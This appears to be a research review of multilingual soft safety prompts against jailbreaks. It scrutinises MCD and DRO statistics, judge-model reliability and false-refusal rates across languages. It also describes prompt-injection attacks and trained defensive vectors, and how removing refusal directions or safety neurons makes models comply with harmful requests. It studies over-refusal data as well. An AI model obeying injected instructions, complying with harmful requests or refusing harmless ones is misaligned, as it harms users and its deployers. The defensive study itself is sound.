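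Without a defence, the largest model, Qwen-2.5-14B, gave harmful answers to 4% or less of the requests in four of the languages. In Irish, it did so for 30% of the MaliciousInstruct requests and 59% of the AdvBench ones. The text prompt raised the Irish rates slightly, to 32% and 64%. MCD is meant to close this kind of gap, but Li and colleagues give no MCD result for this model, even though they include 14B in their list of model sizes on which MCD performs well.

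### What each loss contributes

For the ablations, Li and colleagues trained prompts without one of the four losses. The main text says the Qwen ablation used the 14B model, but the ablation scores match the 7B model's.

| Prompt | OpenChat, MaliciousInstruct | Qwen-7B, MaliciousInstruct | Qwen-7B, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text safety prompt | 28.2% | 23.0% | 18.2% |
| Full MCD | 4.0% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
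| Without L_m | 15.6% | 7.6% | 10.0% |
| Without L_h | 6.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Without L_r | 7.8% | 4.4% | 9.0% |
| Without L_U | 4.0% | 6.4% | 10.8% |

Adding L_m and the rotation of centre languages to the parallel design cut the MaliciousInstruct rate from 15.6% to 4.0% on OpenChat and from 7.6% to 2.0% on Qwen. Li and colleagues credit L_m with the whole improvement, but the row without L_m is the parallel design, so it lacks the rotation too.

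Without the refusal loss, L_r, DRO was barely safer than the text prompt in Zheng and colleagues' ablation, but MCD kept more than four-fifths of its improvement over the text prompt on MaliciousInstruct. This is surprising because L_m doesn't favor refusal and the harmfulness loss, L_h, did little by itself in DRO. Perhaps the refusal and harmfulness scores overlap more when training covers five languages. The prompt may instead have made the answers vaguer or less coherent, which would also lower the attack success rate. Li and colleagues could have checked for this by measuring general usefulness for the ablated prompts, but they report it only for complete ones.

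Removing L_U, the loss that limits other changes to the hidden state, did not change the average on OpenChat. On Qwen, removing it raised the Danish rate from 2% to 15% on MaliciousInstruct and from 6% to 18% on AdvBench. With only one result per prompt, we can't tell whether L_U protects Danish in particular or whether that training run happened to go badly.

### The significance tests

The second version of the paper marks all six of MCD's averages in the main table as significantly better than the other methods' (p < 0.05). The p-values in its appendix don't support this for OpenChat on MaliciousInstruct, where p = 0.083 for MCD against the parallel design and p = 0.092 for MCD against the mixture. The appendix text mentions only the first of these two exceptions. The difference between the mixture and DRO on the same model and benchmark is also not significant (p = 0.054). The text says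 that MCD beats DRO significantly, but the p-value table has no column for that comparison.

Li and colleagues describe the tests as paired t-tests across the five languages. A paired t-test compares the average difference between two defences with how much that difference varies from language to language. For OpenChat on MaliciousInstruct, MCD did worse than the parallel design by 1 point in one language and better by 5, 12, 13 and 29 points in the other four. The mean difference is 11.6 points with a standard error of 5.0, so t = 2.30, which gives the reported p-value of 0.083.

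This method doesn't reproduce the other rows. On AdvBench, the same comparison for OpenChat has differences of −2, −1, 4, 2 and 35. Their mean is 7.6 with a standard error of 6.9, so p is about 0.33, but the table lists 0.0001. Testing individual requests instead wouldn't explain all the rows either. For Qwen on MaliciousInstruct, MCD let through 10 of 500 requests and the parallel design let through 38, which would give a p-value well below 0.001, but the table lists 0.022.

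The missing test of MCD against DRO, run on the five language scores, gives p = 0.02 for Qwen on MaliciousInstruct and between 0.05 and 0.18 in the other five cases. These results are weak mostly because five languages are too few for a t-test to detect much, especially when the differences are very uneven. MCD still has lower rates than DRO in 28 of 30 comparisons, but the printed p-values add little to that evidence.

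None of these tests would show how much the result depends on the training run. Repeating the training with different random seeds would, but Li and colleagues report no repeats. No independent replication seems to have appeared since they published the method in November 2025. Jiang and colleagues describe MCD as earlier work on multilingual defence but do not test it in their comparison of methods. Bu and colleagues use their consistency loss in safety training that changes the model's weights, so its success would not confirm MCD's scores.

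### How far to trust the judge model

All of MCD's safety scores come from one judge model, Llama-Guard-2-8B. Li and colleagues checked it in English, Danish and Greek, but not in Korean or Irish. They appear to have tested it on labeled harmful requests rather than answers. On MaliciousInstruct, it recognized 89% of the harmful requests in English, 63% in Danish and 66% in Greek. On AdvBench, it recognized 89% in Danish and 88% in Greek. For English AdvBench, the paper lists 96% accuracy and 89% recall. Accuracy and recall should be equal when every item is harmful, so the recall figure is probably a copying error.

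If the judge misses harmful answers at similar rates, the scores are too low. Let t be the true attack success rate, r the share of harmful answers that the judge recognizes and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then

m = r t + f (1 − t)

On the harmless training questions, the judge raised no false alarms in English and one in 100 in Danish and Greek. Setting the false-alarm rate f to zero gives m = rt, so the true rate t is m/r. The table uses the MaliciousInstruct figures.

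| | English | Danish | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items recognized | 89% | 63% | 66% |
| Measured rate if the true rate is 20% | 17.8% | 12.6% | 13.2% |
| True rate if the measured rate is 10% | 11.2% | 15.9% | 15.2% |

A model that is equally unsafe in all three languages would therefore look safer in Danish and Greek than in English. With MCD, OpenChat's measured MaliciousInstruct rates were 3% in English and 8% in Greek. The correction raises them to 3.4% and 12.1%, so the gap grows from 5 to almost 9 points.

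The judge's misses have less effect on comparisons between defences in one language. In Danish, OpenChat's rate of harmful answers was 12% with DRO and 2% with MCD. Dividing both by 0.63 to correct for the misses gives 19% and 3.2%, so MCD still has one-sixth of DRO's rate. This assumes the judge misses the same share of harmful answers with both defences. If MCD's remaining harmful answers are worded more cautiously, the judge may miss a larger share of them, which would make MCD look better than it is.

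The correction probably goes too far for Danish. If the judge recognized only 63% of harmful answers and never flagged safe ones, no measured rate could exceed 63%. Yet Mistral's Danish rate on MaliciousInstruct was 77% without a defence and 82% with the perplexity filter. Either the judge recognizes harmful answers much better than harmful requests, or it also flags many safe answers, and we can't determine which by checking it on requests.

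The judge appears to have labelled some harmless answers in Irish as harmful. Li and colleagues print some of OpenChat's answers in English translation, including four to a request for ways to stalk and harass someone by phone. Without a defence, the answer mainly repeats the request as a numbered list. With the text prompt, it is a nonsensical list about using a phone. The judge labelled both "harmful", along with the DRO answer, which gives usable advice on calling someone anonymously. With MCD, the answer treats the user as a victim of harassment and offers safety advice. This is clearly better, but it rests on a misunderstanding and isn't a refusal. Some of MCD's improvement in Irish may therefore come from replacing gibberish that the judge flagged, without making the answers any less dangerous.

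Results from another judge make it more plausible that the Irish rates in the MCD tests are too high. According to Li and colleagues, Llama-3-8B without a defence had rates of 38% and 43% on the two benchmarks in Irish, compared with 3% and 7% in Danish. Neuwinger and colleagues, who used a judge with 120 billion parameters, found a lower rate in Irish (4.6%) than in Danish (10.5%) for Llama-3.1-8B. This is only a hint, because the model version and the requests were also different.

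A third label for unusable answers would help. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* had GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 sort the same Llama-3-8B answers into safe, unsafe and invalid. In Swahili, GPT-4o labeled 94 of about 315 answers invalid and Claude labeled 71. A judge with only two labels would have to call each of these safe or unsafe. The two judges nearly agreed on the number of unsafe answers in English (9 and 8) but not in Korean (34 and 49), so even much stronger judges can disagree about how many answers are unsafe in one of MCD's languages.

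Other groups have validated judges on actual answers in every language they tested. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, had two people grade 300 answers in ten languages, with help from native speakers in three and Google Translate in the others. The graders and GPT-5.2 agreed 93% to 97% of the time on whether an answer was safe. Agreement can be lower, as in *IndicSafe* (2026), which reports a kappa of about 0.64 between GPT-4o and bilingual human raters on South Asian languages (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Li and colleagues at least published scores for some languages, while *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists several multilingual studies that don't report reliability for each language.

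### Machine-translated requests

Li and colleagues don't report having speakers of each language check their Google Translate versions. Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Translation?* that some kinds of harm survive translation almost intact, while others become distorted or disappear. If a request loses its harmful meaning, even an undefended model will give it a harmless answer. Such errors lower the rates for every defence and make a language look safer than it is, but they don't by themselves favour MCD.

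Translation quality may have only a small effect on average. Zhang, Patel and colleagues analyzed 1.9 million answers to MultiJail requests and estimated how much harder each request was to refuse in another language, beyond what the model and the language in general would explain. Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in this measure, but a few severe mistranslations caused some of the most extreme cases. MultiJail's translators were native speakers, so machine translation into Irish could be worse.

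Another problem could favor MCD over DRO. MCD's training questions and test requests are both translations. If the same software produced them, MCD may have adapted partly to the style of machine-translated Danish or Irish, which DRO never encountered in training. People who write in their own language may phrase things differently. *AfriGuard* (2026) avoids some of these problems with moderate effort. It also used Google Translate, but annotators then reviewed the prompts for accuracy, natural wording and any change in safe or unsafe intent.

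MultiJail, which includes Korean but not Danish, Greek or Irish, therefore provides a partial check. Qwen-2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 31 of the 315 Korean requests with the text prompt, 29 with DRO and 7 with MCD. In English, it gave 37, 33 and 14. The paper's text gives MCD's Korean rate as 6.35%, which would be 20 answers, still fewer than with the text prompt or DRO. So MCD's advantage in Korean is not just an effect of machine translation, at least on this model.

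### The cost to ordinary users

Li and colleagues tested general usefulness with AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. They report results for only one model, Mistral-7B. Its win rate, adjusted for answer length, was 29.55% without a defence, 25.21% with MCD and 24.31% with DRO. MCD reduced the win rate by about a seventh, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that MCD does not compromise general performance. The perplexity filter reduced the win rate to 17.23%, so it evidently interfered with many ordinary requests, and it stopped almost no harmful ones.

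AlpacaEval is in English, so these scores don't show whether answers in Korean or Irish got worse. They also don't measure false refusals separately. The paper's abstract says that MCD "reduces false refusals", but none of its tables reports a false refusal rate in any language. DRO gives some reason to expect a low rate, because it reduced false refusals in English with the same refusal loss. Li and colleagues could have tested this by translating the 100 harmless test questions that Zheng and colleagues wrote for DRO. For the second version, they could also have used *MORBench*, a set of 8,400 harmless but toxic-looking prompts in seven languages, which *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) had introduced in May.

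Neuwinger and colleagues' results show why testing only in English is not enough. They fine-tuned several small models on refusals and harmless answers in 44 languages, and for three of the models they report refusals of harmless requests in each language before and after fine-tuning. Their data covers all five of MCD's languages, although they did not train on Irish.

| Language | Apertus-8B | Olmo-3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
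|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20.8% → 6.2% | 10.3% → 10.1% | 6.4% → 5.8% |
| Danish | 16.0% → 4.6% | 1.7% → 26.6% | 4.9% → 3.6% |
| Korean | 5.4% → 10.3% | 1.1% → 36.2% | 1.0% → 5.9% |
| Greek | 10.3% → 4.5% | 0.4% → 10.7% | 1.2% → 3.7% |
| Irish | 3.5% → 12.0% | 4.4% → 27.1% | 0.0% → 14.8% |

False refusals fell in English on all three models but rose in Korean and Irish on all three. The clearest case is Olmo, whose attack success rate in Korean dropped from 38.6% to 2.8%, but which also began refusing more than a third of the harmless Korean requests. Human raters disputed many of the "harmless" labels in this dataset, so the absolute figures may be too high, but the same labels apply before and after training. The training changed the models' weights, so a soft safety prompt could have different side effects.

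Before the training, all three models refused harmless requests more often in English than in Korean, Greek or Irish. Larger models can show the same pattern. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili, while Gemini refused none in either language. The rate of false refusals also depends on the task. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026), which asked models to rewrite hate speech in harmless terms, found many more false refusals in Spanish than in Chinese. *HealMed* (2026) found hardly any false refusals on medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 2% of the questions in Zulu and 1.5% in Swahili, and the newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall.

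## Does the protection reach languages left out of training?

MCD's training covers five languages, and adding a sixth means translating the questions and training the prompt again. People write to language models in far more languages than anyone is likely to cover this way. A soft safety prompt would be much more useful if it also worked in untrained languages, meaning those missing from the prompt's own training data. (The model itself must have learned something of these languages from its general training text, or it couldn't answer in them at all.)

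Three experiments test whether protection transfers to languages left out of training. Li and colleagues tried DRO prompts trained in English on requests in four other languages, and MCD prompts trained in five languages on requests in Italian and Arabic. A group in Brazil trained a related kind of soft prompt in Portuguese to resist a different attack, then tested it in four other European languages. Protection often carried over, but how far depended heavily on the model. Irish is the only low-resource language in the three experiments, and DRO helped there on three of five models.

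### DRO trained only on English

All 200 of DRO's training questions are in English, so it was not trained on Danish, Korean, Greek or Irish. Li and colleagues included DRO to compare it with MCD, but its scores also show whether its protection transfers to these languages. DRO's training starts from the text safety prompt, so the difference in scores between the two shows what the training added. The table combines MaliciousInstruct and AdvBench, for a total of 200 requests per language. Each cell gives the attack success rate with the text prompt, then with DRO.

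| Model | English | Danish | Korean | Greek | Irish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 58.5% → 9.5% | 52.5% → 13.5% | 58.5% → 15.0% | 49.5% → 49.5% | 26.5% → 13.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 34.0% → 15.5% | 43.0% → 32.5% | 37.5% → 19.5% | 32.0% → 20.5% | 33.5% → 20.5% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 6.5% → 3.0% | 19.5% → 13.5% | 30.5% → 16.5% | 35.5% → 47.5% | 49.5% → 51.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 12.0% → 10.0% | 19.0% → 21.5% | 8.0% → 7.5% | 18.5% → 32.5% | 45.5% → 47.0% |
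| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% → 0.5% | 1.0% → 8.0% | 0.5% → 6.0% | 4.5% → 6.5% | 9.0% → 3.5% |

Transfer was strongest on Mistral-7B. Training in English cut harmful answers in Danish and Korean by about three-quarters, close to the 84% cut in English. Similarity to English doesn't seem to explain much here, because Korean is unrelated to English but gained as much as Danish, which is closely related.

Results in Greek did not improve on Mistral and got worse on three other models. Most of the increase on Qwen-2.5-7B came from a 27-point rise on AdvBench. The standard error is about 6 points, so the choice of requests can't explain the rise, although an unlucky training run could. The judge model is an unlikely cause, since it recognized harmful AdvBench requests about as well in Greek as in Danish. The form of the requests may have contributed, because AdvBench's Greek commands differ from DRO's English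 "How to" questions in both language and form. But on OpenChat the Greek rate rose by at least 10 points on both benchmarks.

OpenChat is the clearest case of protection failing to transfer. With DRO, it gave harmful answers to only 3% of the English requests but to about half of the Greek and Irish ones, so testing the prompt only in English would have missed the failure.

DRO barely helped Qwen-2.5-7B in English, so there was little protection to transfer. Across the four untrained languages combined, the model gave harmful answers to 27.1% of requests with DRO, 22.8% with the text prompt and 20.6% with no safety prompt.

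A written prompt can carry over too. On Llama-3-8B, the English text prompt cut the average rate in the other four languages from 20.9% to 3.8%. After DRO training, the average was 6.0%. The increase is small, but the rate rose in three of the four languages, so the training may have undone a little of the text prompt's benefit.

The models that gained the most protection in English also tended to gain the most in other languages. On Mistral, the attack success rate fell by 49 points in English and by an average of 24 in the other languages. On Qwen-2.5-3B, the drops were 18.5 and 13 points. The other three models improved by less than 4 points in English and by at most 2 on average in the other languages. This suggests that some apparent failures of transfer occurred because training gave little protection even in English, though the evidence comes from only five models with one training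 run each.

Across all five models and both benchmarks, DRO beat the text prompt in 25 of the 40 comparisons in untrained languages, lost in 14 and tied in one. Other defences have also had mixed results. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested simple defences on six models in ten languages and found that they could be effective, but their success depended on both the language and the model.

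### MCD on Italian and Arabic

Li and colleagues tested transfer from MCD on one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, using the 315 MultiJail requests. MCD's training data included English and Korean but not Italian or Arabic. The table gives the number of harmful answers, with percentages in brackets.

| Defence | English | Korean | Italian | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 (9.2%) | 32 (10.2%) | 36 (11.4%) | 26 (8.3%) |
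| Text safety prompt | 37 (11.7%) | 31 (9.8%) | 32 (10.2%) | 28 (8.9%) |
| DRO | 33 (10.5%) | 29 (9.2%) | 38 (12.1%) | 38 (12.1%) |
| MCD | 14 (4.4%) | 7 (2.2%) | 16 (5.1%) | 14 (4.4%) |

Compared with no defence, MCD cut harmful answers by 56% in Italian and 46% in Arabic, the two languages left out of training. It cut them by 52% in English, so the prompt protected the two languages about as well as English.

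The numbers are small enough for chance to matter. If we treat the answers with and without MCD as separate random samples, the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 2 to 11 percentage points in Italian and from about 0 to 8 in Arabic. The Arabic result on its own is borderline. MCD's lead over DRO is clearer, with intervals of roughly 3 to 11 points in Italian and 3 to 12 in Arabic. Both defences faced the same requests, so comparing them request by request would probably narrow these intervals, but Li and colleagues report only totals. The intervals also leave out variation between training runs.

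Comparing Korean with Italian and Arabic should show whether being in the training data gives a language extra protection, but the paper gives two conflicting figures for Korean. The table lists 7 harmful answers, which would mean a 78% reduction, much larger than in Italian or Arabic. The rate in the text would mean a 38% reduction, smaller than in either. The text also gives the attack success rates in Italian and Arabic as 16 and 14, which are counts, not percentages.

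MCD succeeded where DRO failed, which suggests that training on several languages also helps in languages left out of training. Li and colleagues did not test the mixture or the parallel design on MultiJail, so it is unclear whether the multilingual loss is necessary. A prompt that simply made Qwen refuse more requests of every kind would produce the same pattern, and nobody tested harmless requests in Italian or Arabic. Nobody checked the judge model in those languages either.

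Without a defence, Qwen was about as safe in Italian and Arabic as in English, so the experiment shows protection spreading between languages in which the model was already similarly safe. It doesn't show that a soft prompt can close the gap in a language where the model starts out much less safe, which is the problem MCD is meant to solve.

Neither language is low-resource. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, following Deng and colleagues' grouping, counts Italian as high-resource and Arabic as medium-resource. MultiJail also contains the low-resource languages Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Li and colleagues write that they left out extremely low-resource languages because there were no verifiable resources for evaluation. Native speakers had already translated the MultiJail requests, so Li and colleagues presumably lacked a judge model they could trust.

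### Five vectors against prompt injection

The third experiment concerns prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the data a model is working on. For example, a model summarizing customer emails may obey a sentence in one of them that tells it to do something else. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* that this is a different problem from a jailbreak, because the user asked for nothing wrong. Their defence, like a soft safety prompt, puts a few trained vectors, called DefensiveTokens, in front of the input to a frozen model.

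They train the vectors in three steps:

1. Take about 51,000 ordinary instructions, many with some data attached, and let the undefended model answer them.
2. Leave half of the examples as they are. Insert an extra instruction into the data of the other half, in one of two ways.
3. Put five random vectors before each input and adjust them so that the model gives its original answer, whether or not the extra instruction is there.

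Training uses the plain prompt-tuning loss, with the model's original answer as the target. In the unchanged half of the data, the target is what the model would have written anyway, so training discourages the vectors from altering ordinary answers. In the other half, the loss is low only if the model ignores the inserted instruction. The five vectors contain about 20,000 numbers, and training takes an hour on four large graphics cards. On the largest benchmark, handwritten injections succeeded 0.24% of the time on average across four models, compared with above 11% for other defences that leave the model unchanged.

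Fuziwara Filho, de Aguiar and Traina (2026), in *A Cross-Lingual Security Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Small Language Models*, trained five such vectors in Portuguese only. Their data came from Brazilian patients' questions to doctors, with 45,000 questions for training and 4,375 for testing. They added injections to half of the training questions and to all of the test questions. Each injection told the model to print a certain word in place of a medical answer. For the tests in other languages, translation software turned the injections into Spanish, French, English and German. These are the attack success rates without the vectors and then with them:

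| Language of the injection | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Phi-4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (trained) | 99.6% → 3.5% | 18.4% → 3.9% | 53.6% → 18.5% |
| Spanish | 44.3% → 0.2% | 4.5% → 0.5% | 61.1% → 26.0% |
| French | 48.2% → 3.4% | 5.7% → 3.3% | 47.3% → 16.3% |
| English | 99.2% → 1.7% | 9.9% → 1.2% | 67.0% → 15.4% |
| German | 47.1% → 0.4% | 1.2% → 0.1% | 44.7% → 18.4% |

On Qwen, the vectors stopped nearly all injections in all five languages, and attacks succeeded slightly less often in the four languages left out of training than in Portuguese. Phi-4 Mini remained much easier to attack, but poor transfer explains little of this, since the vectors removed 65% of successful attacks in Portuguese and between 58% and 77% in the other languages. The smallest improvement was in Spanish, the closest relative of Portuguese among the four. As with DRO, the results depended more on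 the model than on the language.

The test was easier than it looks, because only the injected text changed language, while the instruction to the model and the patient's question stayed in Portuguese. A model can ignore a foreign sentence in a Portuguese document because of its language, whatever it says. Qwen already did this to some extent without the vectors. When the injection was an extra instruction at the end of the data, Qwen followed it 99% of the time in Portuguese and English, but only 8% of the time in Spanish, 13% in French and 6% in German. Because Qwen didn't tend to ignore English, the drop in English from 99.2% to 1.7% is better evidence than the drops in the other three languages. Even in English, though, the vectors may have trained the model to follow only the Portuguese part of the input.

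A soft safety prompt has a harder task because, if a harmful request is entirely in Swahili, the model has to understand Swahili well enough to detect the harm.

The study has other limitations. The same seven types of injection appeared in training and testing, so only the language was new. All five languages are European and have plenty of text online. The study counted an attack as successful if the answer contained a certain string of letters, which was a short stem for four of the languages but a whole word for German. If a model obeyed a German injection but printed the word in Portuguese, the attack would count as a failure, so the German rates may be too low. Fuziwara Filho and colleagues also don't report whether the vectors affected the medical answers, and a model that wrote nonsense would pass their test.

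They conclude that the vectors are a robust defence for multilingual applications. Their results show that a soft prompt trained in one language can affect how a model handles text in another, but show little about harmful requests or languages the model knows poorly.

### Soft prompts on ordinary tasks

Researchers studied whether soft prompts carry over between languages before anyone tested this for safety prompts. Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Tuning for Cross-Lingual Transfer*, trained soft prompts to sort texts into seven topics, such as travel or politics. The training texts were all in English. They tested the prompts in 52 languages on four small multilingual models, either keeping the model frozen or training its weights together with the prompt.

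All four models did better on average when kept frozen. These are the accuracies for BLOOM-1.1B after training on eight English examples per topic. Random guessing would give about 14%.

| Language | Prompt and model trained | Only the prompt trained |
|---|---|---|
| English | 69.4% | 75.1% |
| Bengali | 46.7% | 71.8% |
| Telugu | 27.0% | 66.1% |
| Vietnamese | 43.9% | 64.6% |
| Swahili | 25.1% | 49.8% |
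| Yoruba | 16.3% | 33.2% |

The gap between Telugu and English shrank from 42 points to 9. Philippy and colleagues also found that accuracy generally depended less on a language's similarity to English when the model stayed frozen. They suggest that training the model's weights on English disturbs what it has learned about other languages, while a soft prompt leaves that knowledge largely intact.

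Freezing the model did not beat full training in every language. It gave lower accuracy in Gujarati, Marathi, Malayalam and Odia on the smaller BLOOM model, and slightly lower accuracy in Swahili and Thai on the larger XGLM model. Full training also did worse in English on BLOOM-1.1B, so part of the frozen model's advantage on that model comes from learning the task itself better.

In Yoruba, the frozen model did twice as well as the fully trained one, but it still got two out of three texts wrong. A soft prompt relies on what the model already knows, so it can't make up for a language the model never learned properly. *Cross-Prompt Encoder for Low-Performing Languages* (2025) is a later attempt to design soft prompts specifically for languages in which models do badly.

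Philippy and colleagues also tried prompts of 1 to 30 vectors and found that transfer got worse when the prompt was too long. MCD starts from a written prompt of about 80 words, so it trains at least about 80 vectors. Li and colleagues didn't vary the length, but a shorter prompt might carry over better to untrained languages, and this would be easy to test.

### African and South or Southeast Asian languages

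No published study seems to have tested a trained soft safety prompt in an African, South Asian or Southeast Asian language. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, an August 2026 systematic review of 50 studies, describes fine-tuning, preference training, weight editing and layer swapping, but no soft prompts. It also finds that researchers have rarely validated safety methods in African languages. *MIPIAD* (2026) reports a similar gap for prompt injection, where none of the earlier defences it reviews had been tested on Bengali.

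Researchers can run such a test with existing requests. Besides MultiJail, the review lists IndicJR for jailbreaks in South Asian languages, SEA-SafeguardBench for Southeast Asia, and LSR for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. *TukaBench* (2026) is a newer set of jailbreaks for African languages.

The closest evidence so far comes from methods that change the model's weights. The self-distillation study compared several of these on Qwen-3-8B, using training data in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. The table gives attack success rates on MultiJail in five languages left out of training, before training and after training with each of seven standard methods.

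| Language | Before training | After training, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 14.0% | 6.0% to 10.2% |
| Korean | 13.3% | 5.7% to 13.3% |
| Thai | 9.5% | 2.5% to 8.9% |
| Javanese | 19.7% | 21.0% to 35.9% |
| Swahili | 94.9% | 94.3% to 96.2% |

All seven methods made responses safer in Italian and Thai, but none made them safer in Javanese or noticeably changed the results in Swahili. A good result in Italian is therefore weak evidence about Swahili. On a second set of requests, the methods slightly lowered the rate of unsafe responses in Javanese, while the Swahili rate stayed near 97%. The Swahili figures are so far above all the others that they may partly reflect how the judge labels poor Swahili. The study reports that its own method does carry over to untrained languages.

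Neuwinger and colleagues found more encouraging results in a much broader test. They trained models on 44 languages and tested them on 60, and the 16 extra languages gained almost as much safety as the trained ones. This suggests that broad transfer is achievable, but not necessarily with MCD, which trains only a soft prompt on five languages, whereas their training could change all of the models' weights. Fine-tuning also often made the models refuse more harmless requests, but a later round of preference training reversed much of that increase.

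English safety training also seems to transfer only weakly to some African languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) looked at hidden states for harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and found that in most cases less than 10% of the English refusal signal remained.

A test in these languages would need to measure more than the attack success rate. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) gave 500 harmful requests in Hausa to Qwen-2.5-7B, the model that Li and colleagues used for their transfer test. Without any extra safety training, it produced no harmful answers. But the judge, a Gemini model, rated the language of 96% of its answers as poor, and the model often failed to engage with the request. On harmless Hausa requests, it scored only 26% for helpfulness. A soft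 safety prompt could not improve on an attack success rate of zero, so that rate could not show whether the prompt's protection extends to Hausa.

In Li and colleagues' tests, the same model with no defence had high attack success rates in Irish (40% on MaliciousInstruct and 57% on AdvBench). Either Qwen writes much better Irish than Hausa, or the two judges treat broken text differently.

Lemofouet and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on safe answers in Hausa, which made its refusals more fluent. With 3,000 human-corrected examples, false refusals rose from 9.6% to 40.5%. Adding 7,000 uncorrected machine translations brought them down to 24.5%. All versions of the model refused every harmful request, so they differed only in their responses to harmless requests and their ratings for language quality.

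## Why would safety carry over from one language to another, and why might it fail?

A soft safety prompt can protect a language it was not trained on only if the model processes that language in partly the same way as the ones the prompt was trained on. One hypothesis is that a model represents harm and refusal similarly across languages. If so, a prompt that moves harmful requests along one refusal direction should work in every language. Studies since 2025 support much of this for languages with plenty of text in the model's training data. The evidence for low-resource languages is mixed, and almost all of it comes from changing hidden states or weights rather than from soft prompts.

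### What the hypothesis predicts

Suppose a model refuses when a request's score along the refusal direction passes a threshold. A soft prompt trained in English will then work in another language under four conditions:

- The two languages have about the same refusal direction. If their directions are at an angle θ, a shift of size m along the English one raises the other language's refusal score by only m cos θ.
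- The prompt causes a similar shift in both languages. This doesn't follow from a shared direction, because the prompt's vectors interact with the words of the request on their way through the layers.
- Harmful requests start close enough to the threshold for the shift to take them past it.
- Harmful and harmless requests have different scores. Otherwise the prompt will make the model refuse both or neither.

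An invented example shows why the last two conditions are separate. Suppose the model refuses requests that score above 5. Harmless requests average 0 in both English and Swahili, while harmful ones average 10 in English but only 1 in Swahili. Each group has a standard deviation of 0.5. The model refuses harmful requests in English but almost none in Swahili, even though a harmful Swahili request scores higher than a harmless one 92% of the time. A prompt that added 4.5 to every score would make the model refuse 84% of harmful Swahili requests, but also 16% of harmless requests in both languages.

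If all four conditions held in every language, a prompt trained in English would do as well as a multilingual one. The mixture of five languages beat DRO when both were trained on the same number of questions, which is evidence that the conditions don't all hold. Training on several languages should help most in languages where the shift or the starting scores differ from English, because the refusal loss then penalizes a prompt that works only in English. It is unlikely to help much in languages where the model can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

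### Using one language's refusal direction in another

The most direct way to test whether languages share a refusal direction is to take the direction from one language and apply it in others. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, using 572 harmful requests in each of 14 languages. When they removed the English direction from the models' hidden states, the models complied with harmful requests in every language where they had been refusing. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, raising compliance to around 90% or more on three models.

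Adding the direction is closer to what a safety prompt does. With the English direction added, Gemma 2 9B complied with none of the harmful requests in most languages. In Yoruba, the one clearly low-resource language, compliance fell from 58% to 28%. All the requests were harmful, so the result doesn't show whether the model would have refused harmless ones.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with three more languages. The table shows the model's compliance with harmful requests.

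| Language | Unchanged model | English direction added | English direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 25% | 1% | 100% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% | 98% |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% | 99% |

Adding the direction cut compliance by more than half in Bashkir and Tajik, where the model had refused very little, though Ivanova calls the effect partial. This is encouraging for prompts trained in English, but the evidence comes from one model and machine-translated requests.

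Directions taken from Bashkir and Tajik were much less useful. Removing the Bashkir direction left English compliance at 6%, while removing the Belarusian one raised it to 93%. The Bashkir direction was also almost at right angles to the English one at the layer Ivanova used. But adding the English direction still worked in Bashkir, which suggests that refusal in Bashkir does not rely on an entirely separate mechanism. The Bashkir and Tajik directions were probably less useful because the average difference between harmful and harmless requests is a poor guide to refusal in a language where the model hardly ever refuses. English is therefore probably the safer choice for fitting the refusal direction in a method like MCD.

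This also complicates the finding in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* that harmful requests in four African languages mostly keep less than 10% of the English refusal signal. Those figures come from similar averages at layer 16, so the signal may be stronger at another layer. In Ivanova's test, the Bashkir direction most resembled the English one several layers later than expected, and the Tajik direction several layers earlier. The signal also varies by model. Swahili kept 27% of the English signal in Llama but about −1% in Qwen 2.5.

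### Shared safety neurons

Zhang and colleagues looked for shared machinery in the model's weights. They studied attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens, and defined a neuron as one row or column of an attention matrix. To score a neuron N, they switched it off and measured how far the model's output vector moved, averaged over a set of requests:

I(N) = average of ‖M(x) − M_N(x)‖

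Here M(x) is the output for request x, and M_N(x) is the output without the neuron.

They calculated these scores in each language for 802 jailbreak requests with refusals and for 1,000 ordinary requests with normal answers. In each layer, they took the 3% of neurons that scored highest for the jailbreaks and discarded any that were also in the top 3% for ordinary requests. The neurons that remained are that language's safety neurons. Bengali's shared safety neurons, for example, are those that are also safety neurons in English.

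The next table shows how many percentage points the average attack success rate rose when they disabled these neurons. The averages include English in the first column but not in the second.

| Model and benchmark | All of a language's safety neurons | Only those shared with English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench | 26 | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 33 | 12 |
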